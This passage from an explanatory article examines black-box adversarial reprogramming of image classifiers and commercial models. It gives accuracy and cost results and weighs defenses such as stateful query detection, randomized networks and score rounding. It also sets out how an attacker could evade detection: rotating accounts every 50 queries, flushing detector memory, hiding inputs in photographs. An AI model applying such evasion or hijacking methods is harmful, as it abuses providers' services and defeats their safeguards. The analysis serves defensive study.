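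Oh and colleagues credit much of BlackVIP's advantage to its flexible prompts. *Training Spatial-Frequency Visual Prompts and Probabilistic Clusters for Accurate Black-Box Transfer Learning* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that BAR's frame does not change the image effectively enough. In a test with digits near the edge of the image and a distracting digit in the center, BAR reached 34.0% accuracy and BlackVIP 69.1%, which seems to support this view.

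But a frame learned with exact gradients reached 86.8% on the same test, while one learned with BlackVIP's estimated gradients reached only 16.2%. A good frame evidently exists, but learning from estimated gradients failed to find it. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (Oh, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence for this. With exact gradients, the fixed prompt averaged 63.8% on three datasets and BlackVIP's design averaged 64.6%. BlackVIP probably does better in the black-box setting mainly because it has fewer numbers to learn from noisy estimates. Even so, learning with exact gradients reached the same accuracy as BlackVIP with 50 times fewer updates.

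### Larger tests, and GPT-4o

In 2020, BAR trailed reprogramming with exact gradients by at most 3 points. Zhang and colleagues found a far larger gap in 2026 when they reprogrammed a ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images into a fixed list of labels, for ten datasets with between 10 and 397 classes. BAR's accuracy averaged 20.4%, compared with 56.8% for a program learned with exact gradients. On the satellite image dataset, which has only ten classes, BAR reached 43.1% and the program learned with exact gradients reached 96.7%.

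A poor label mapping cannot explain this, because Zhang and colleagues gave BAR the newer Bayesian mapping. They also used about 1.7 billion queries for BAR, or roughly 8,000 per training image, compared with about 26 in the longest autism runs on Clarifai. However, they took BAR's settings from BlackVIP's developers, who had worked with CLIP, so better tuning might have helped. The 2020 medical tasks also had at most seven classes, although BAR came within 1.4 points of AR in a supplementary test with 50 faces to tell apart. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that BAR generally comes close to AR.

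Zhang and colleagues also tested three newer or commercial models on the satellite images, using 160 images for training and 8,100 for testing. The three included LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which handles text and images.

| Original model | Unaided (%) | BAR (%) | BlackVIP (%) | AReS (%) | Cost of BAR | Cost of AReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
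| LLaVA | 40.1 | 34.1 | 39.4 | 73.1 | about 1 million queries | 160 queries |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 59.1 | 60.1 | 87.2 | $72.20 | $0.30 |
| Clarifai | – | 68.1 | 72.1 | 83.2 | $48.10 | $0.20 |

(AReS is Zhang and colleagues' own method. The costs cover both learning and testing. The Clarifai model has a fixed list of labels, so it cannot attempt the task unaided.)

BAR clearly worked on Clarifai, where random guessing would be about 10% accurate. It made no measurable difference on GPT-4o and made results worse on LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that modern models recognize images despite the added pattern. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mentioned that a photograph of a flower had been altered but still identified the flower.

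Another possible explanation is the way the confidence scores were obtained. GPT-4o does not return a probability for every class by default, so Zhang and colleagues asked it to write a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. A model that writes "0.8" for an image will probably write "0.8" again after BAR changes the image slightly. BAR would then have almost nothing to learn from, as with a service that returns only the top label.

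The LLaVA results also suggest that BAR's main weakness is its search for a program. With exact gradients, reprogramming raised LLaVA's accuracy to 91.3%, so an effective program exists for that model, but BAR did not find it in about a million queries. Only OpenAI could run the same check on GPT-4o. BAR also had a smaller query budget on GPT-4o. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid per test image, the $57.60 they spent on learning would buy about 32,000 queries, or 200 per training image.

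### Reprogramming a local model instead

AReS does not estimate gradients. The user sends each training image to the service once, unaltered, and stores the scores. Next, the user takes a publicly available image model and trains one new layer on top of it to reproduce those scores, which can be for unrelated labels, such as ImageNet categories for photographs of flowers. Finally, the user uses exact gradients to learn an adversarial program for this local model. All later predictions run on the user's own computer and incur no fees.

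On the ten datasets with the ViT-B/16, AReS averaged 45.9% or 50.4%, depending on the local model, against BAR's 20.4%. Much of this improvement has little to do with the service, since reprogramming the better local model directly, without querying the service, gave 45.3%.

The pattern is the same for the satellite images. With CLIP as the service, AReS reached 85.7%, while purely local training, with a program and a new final layer but no service, reached 80.1%. Local training also did better than BAR did on GPT-4o or Clarifai, so a user with those 160 labeled images could have beaten BAR without paying for any queries. AReS adds little unless the service returns detailed scores. When the service returned only its top label, AReS reached 70.7%, practically the same as reprogramming the local model alone (70.6%).

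Calling the service during learning can still help when examples are very scarce. With four training images per class, BlackVIP reached 69.3% on the satellite images, AReS 66.1% and local training 59.7%. A strong service can also have abilities that a small local model cannot learn. CLIP alone recognized 85.9% of food photographs and 65.2% of car models, while AReS reached 68.8% and 43.2%. With a specialized dermatology model as the service, AReS scored 63.6% on skin lesions, barely above the service's own 62.5%.

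Zhang and colleagues are promoting a rival to BAR, and they tested commercial services on only one dataset. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), by largely the same group, also uses a small local model to steer a service. It reports a 250-fold cost advantage over zeroth-order methods on a commercial API, but for a somewhat different problem, adapting a model while it is in use. Independent tests on current commercial models would be more informative, since GPT-4o is now two years old. Recent work on visual reprogramming has not provided them. For example, *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) covers 11 benchmarks but only versions of CLIP.

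## Theft of computing power, forbidden uses and defenses

To illustrate how attackers might steal computing power, Elsayed and colleagues described a cloud photo service that runs an image classifier. An attacker could learn an adversarial program that makes the classifier solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and then open spam accounts in bulk. Elsayed and colleagues saw another major danger: attackers might make a provider's model do tasks the provider's ethical rules forbid.

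Elsayed and colleagues compared adversarial reprogramming (AR) to parasitic computing, in which an attacker exploits network protocols to make other people's computers do calculations, and to "weird machines", attacks in which carefully crafted inputs make a computer run any code the attacker chooses. AR is more limited than a weird machine because it works only within the neural network and gives no access to the computer that runs it. Recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and keep a memory, might be reprogrammed for a wider range of tasks, though Elsayed and colleagues did not test this. Some of these networks can in principle carry out any computation, so an attacker who found adversarial programs for a few simple operations, such as raising and lowering a counter, could combine them to perform other tasks.

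BAR makes these scenarios more plausible because, unlike AR, it doesn't need access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret. But Tsai and colleagues present BAR as transfer learning for people with little data and computing power, and the main text of their paper does not discuss misuse. The 2020 press coverage had the same emphasis. TechTalks quoted Pin-Yu Chen, one of BAR's developers, on how the method estimates gradients and on its promise for transfer learning, but not on its risks.

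BAR also does not fully fit the photo-service example, because it needs confidence scores and a photo service may show its customers only albums and search results. The attacker would also need many solved CAPTCHAs as training data.

### Payment, permission and concealment

Whether reprogramming is theft of computing power depends on who pays for the queries. Tsai and colleagues paid for every query, so this was not theft. To steal computing power, an attacker would need a free or flat-rate service, or someone else's account.

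Even then, the attacker would gain little. The longest autism run on Clarifai took 24,000 queries of one image each. Computing an exact gradient takes roughly three times as much work as processing an image, so the same amount of computing would give about 8,000 exact gradients on a local network, which an ordinary graphics card can compute in minutes. The attacker needs labeled examples anyway and could use them to train a local model. In the 2026 satellite-image test, such a model was more accurate than BAR on commercial services. Theft makes more sense for someone who already has a working program and wants a very large number of free predictions.

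A paying customer can still break the provider's rules. Tsai and colleagues do not discuss whether Clarifai's and Microsoft's terms allowed their experiments. For a forbidden task, however, an attacker can often download an open model and run it where no provider can enforce rules. The attacker benefits from reprogramming a commercial model only if that model has an ability that open models lack and that BAR can use. The evidence for this is weak so far, since BAR made no measurable difference on GPT-4o.

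The provider may be able to identify the new task from the queries, but an automated check of the answers would be less informative. With the usual frame, the new image sits unaltered in the center, so an employee who looked at the queries would see brain scans or CAPTCHAs. The label mapping stays on the user's computer, so the provider's records would contain "tench" and "goldfish", not "autism". An attacker could also hide the image in an ordinary photograph. Elsayed and colleagues did this using exact gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. Tsai and colleagues did not try to hide anything.

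### How people abuse AI models in practice

There seems to be no published case of an attacker using adversarial reprogramming outside research. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a list compiled by Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, illustrates reprogramming only with the square-counting experiment and the CAPTCHA scenario, which it calls hypothetical. For another kind of attack, it cites a real incident in which users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it.

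Attackers have easier ways to use models they have not paid for. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking* describes a case, discovered by the security company Sysdig, in which attackers used stolen credentials to reach language models in the cloud. They checked which models the service had enabled and set up a reverse proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests, to give cybercriminals access. This gives the criminals a general-purpose model without having to learn an adversarial program. Even without stolen credentials, if a shop runs its customer-service chatbot on a general language model and has not restricted it, a visitor may be able to get free help with homework or code just by asking. The shop then pays for a task it never meant to offer, much as in the 2018 scenario.

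### What security guides advise

Several industry security guides name reprogramming. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes it as using a public model's computing power for another task. Siva Kumar and colleagues list it among 11 kinds of deliberate attack and note that it does not violate access controls in the traditional sense. The attacker submits inputs like any other user, so there is no break-in to detect.

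Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* rates the threat "important to critical" but treats it as abuse by a customer. It recommends strong authentication, control over who may use the model, closing offenders' accounts, and a deadline for fixing reported problems. It says a company is more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident. Microsoft's guide to ranking AI vulnerabilities (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) also calls the threat an "abuse/account takedown scenario".

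This advice is sensible but includes no way to recognize a reprogrammer. Someone using BAR can have a valid account and a valid credit card, so authentication does not help, and the provider can close the account only after noticing the reprogramming. Microsoft's example involves outsiders building a poorly protected face recognition API into harmful apps, such as a deepfake generator. They could do that with the API's ordinary face recognition, without an adversarial program, so the example also has little to do with reprogramming.

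*AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a guide by two Ericsson employees, lists reprogramming as one of four threats specific to AI. It recommends protecting the model's parameters, watching for unusual behavior, and updating the model regularly. An update could force a BAR user to learn a new program and pay for the queries again, but it could also disrupt honest customers whose software depends on the old model's scores. For attacks that extract information from a model, the guide suggests limiting the number of queries, which should also slow BAR.

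Government and nonprofit catalogs give the topic less prominence. The index of attacks in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, has no entry for reprogramming. The nearest heading is "Misuse Violations", which covers only generative AI and lists only prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to override a model's instructions. The nonprofit MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI has an entry called *Cost Harvesting*, which describes attackers who deliberately run up a victim's bill. The entry distinguishes this from resource hijacking, or using a victim's AI resources for one's own purposes, which would include reprogramming someone's free service.

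### Detecting queries that are too similar

BAR leaves a trace that a provider can look for. To estimate a gradient, it submits each training image q + 1 times with tiny changes to the program, while most customers have no reason to send dozens of nearly identical images. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, tested a defense that takes advantage of this. Other researchers had designed it to catch people searching for adversarial examples. It works as follows:

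1. A small neural network, the encoder, converts each submitted image into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector stores this list with the user's earlier ones.
3. Once the user has at least 50 stored queries, the detector finds the 50 closest to each new query and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query, and the provider can close the account.

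Comparing encodings works better than comparing pixels because a small shift or rotation can change almost every pixel. Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of ImageNet photographs. For a pair whose encodings are a distance D apart, the loss is

½D² if both photographs belong to the same category

½ max(0, 1 − D)² if they belong to different categories

Training therefore pulls photographs of the same category together and pushes those of different categories at least a distance of 1 apart. The two encoders, one for each input size, reached only about 63% and 64% accuracy. That may be good enough here, since near-copies of an image should be much easier to match than two different photographs of, say, a goldfish.

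Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector falsely flagged 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used BAR to reprogram two ImageNet networks for grading diabetic eye disease and identifying skin lesions. After each flag, they cleared the detector's memory, as if the attacker had opened a new account. Since the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge another one, it can raise at most one flag per 51 queries. The table compares the number of flags with this maximum.

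| New task | Original model | q | Queries | Flags | Share of possible flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | AlexNet | 55 | 134,400 | 2,266 | 86.0 |
| Retinopathy | ResNet 50 | 55 | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.9 |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | 65 | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet 50 | 65 | 51,480 | 973 | 96.4 |

With slightly smaller values of q, the shares ranged from 83% to 94%. If every flag closed an account, the attacker in the last row would have needed almost a thousand accounts.

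A complete attack would probably need far more queries. The query counts equal the number of test images times q + 1, which for skin lesions is 780 × 66 = 51,480. But Zheng and colleagues trained each program on 7,800 images in ten passes, which would take about 5.1 million queries. They do not explain the difference. At the same detection rate, 5.1 million queries would produce about 97,000 flags.

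An attacker can reduce the number of queries by first learning a program on a local network with exact gradients and then adjusting it through the API. In one test with skin lesions and ResNet 50, this took 8,580 queries, led to 144 flags and reached 80.4% accuracy, slightly more than the 79.1% that BAR reached from queries alone. Detection was generally less complete when the attacker made fewer queries. The provider cannot observe the local work, and MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) notes this difficulty for attacks prepared offline in general.

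### Honest customers and adaptive attackers

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who submits 10,000 ordinary photographs would set off about ten false alarms, so a provider could hardly close accounts after a single flag. If it waited for several flags, an attacker could send more queries from each account before it was closed.

The rate could also be much higher for customers whose images are similar. Zheng and colleagues set it using photographs from 1,000 varied categories, but a clinic might send only retinal images, and a factory only pictures of the same part. In their runs with q = 5, BAR would submit only six versions of each image per pass, too few to supply the 50 nearest queries, yet the detector still raised more than two-thirds of the possible flags. Apparently it also matched different medical images with one another, perhaps partly because they shared a frame. This might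 help it catch an attacker who has finished learning and is only using the program. But an honest clinic's images might look just as similar, and Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

They acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. The simplest evasion would be to switch accounts after every 50 queries, because the detector cannot flag any of an account's first 50. For the 51,480 queries in the table, this would take 1,030 accounts, only slightly more than the 973 that the detector would have closed. The defense would therefore be a serious obstacle if opening each account required a new credit card, but a minor one if an email address were enough.

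Zheng and colleagues also assumed that the detector has unlimited memory. Each query is stored as 256 numbers, or about one kilobyte, so a million queries need only about one gigabyte, but comparing each new query with all the earlier ones takes time. If the provider kept only recent queries, an attacker could push the suspicious ones out of memory by sending unrelated photographs in between. This would not work with unlimited memory, because the detector looks only at the closest matches.

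Even a perfect detector of this kind would recognize BAR's training method without identifying the task. It could therefore flag a hospital that pays for every query and miss a forbidden task learned without near-identical images. It would also find much less evidence of methods such as AReS, which submits each training image only once and unaltered.

### Randomized networks

A provider can also make the model harder to reprogram. Adversarial training barely hindered AR in 2018, but Wang, Wang and colleagues had more success with randomness in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019). They split a network into blocks and give each block several versions, called channels, with the same structure but different weights. For each input, a switch picks one channel per block at random. With two blocks of 30 channels each, an image can take any of 900 paths through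 the network. An attacker then needs a program that works on all these paths.

Wang and colleagues train the channels one block at a time. Once the first block is finished, they freeze its weights and switch randomly among its channels while they train the second, so the second learns to work with every version of the first. Each path ends up about as accurate as the original network. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from 79.17% to 78.69% with 30 channels per block. Classifying an image takes little extra computation because only one path is active, but the provider has to train and store 60 channels.

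The test of random switching as a defense against reprogramming used a CIFAR-10 network to read MNIST digits. The usual frame worked poorly on this small network, so the attacker got a more flexible way to transform the input, which reached 95.07% accuracy without the defense. Random switching reduced the attacker's accuracy substantially, and by more than other random defenses, such as adding noise or switching off some of the network's units.

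However, the attacker in this test had white-box access, and the network was small. Pin-Yu Chen helped develop both this defense and BAR, but the main experiments in the BAR paper do not test BAR against the defense. Random switching could well be a bigger problem for BAR than for AR. BAR estimates slopes by dividing each change in the loss by the step size, 0.01. If a switch of paths between two queries changes the loss by 0.02, the estimated slope is off by 2. The attacker can reduce this error by averaging repeated queries, but that costs more money and gives a stateful detector more near-copies to find. Experiments are needed to test whether random switching and a stateful detector work together as well as this suggests.

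### Withholding confidence scores

The simplest technical defense against BAR is for the API to return only the top label, since BAR as described cannot learn without scores. But many honest customers need the scores. For example, a website that screens uploaded pictures may delete those with a score of 0.99 for "gore" and send those with a score of 0.60 to a human moderator. With labels alone, it could not tell the two apart.

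Rounding the scores is a milder option. Microsoft recommends it against model stealing, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy, and argues that most legitimate users do not need several decimal places. Microsoft does not list rounding as a defense against reprogramming, but it should interfere with BAR too. Rounding to two decimals would hide a shift from 0.160 to 0.161, so the estimated slope would be zero.

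The attacker could respond with larger steps, which change the scores more but give a less accurate estimate of the slope at the current program. Withholding the scores would not fully prevent reprogramming either, since Neekhara and colleagues had already reprogrammed text classifiers using only their output labels. For most providers, rounding is probably the better first measure, because it affects honest customers little and should make BAR more expensive.
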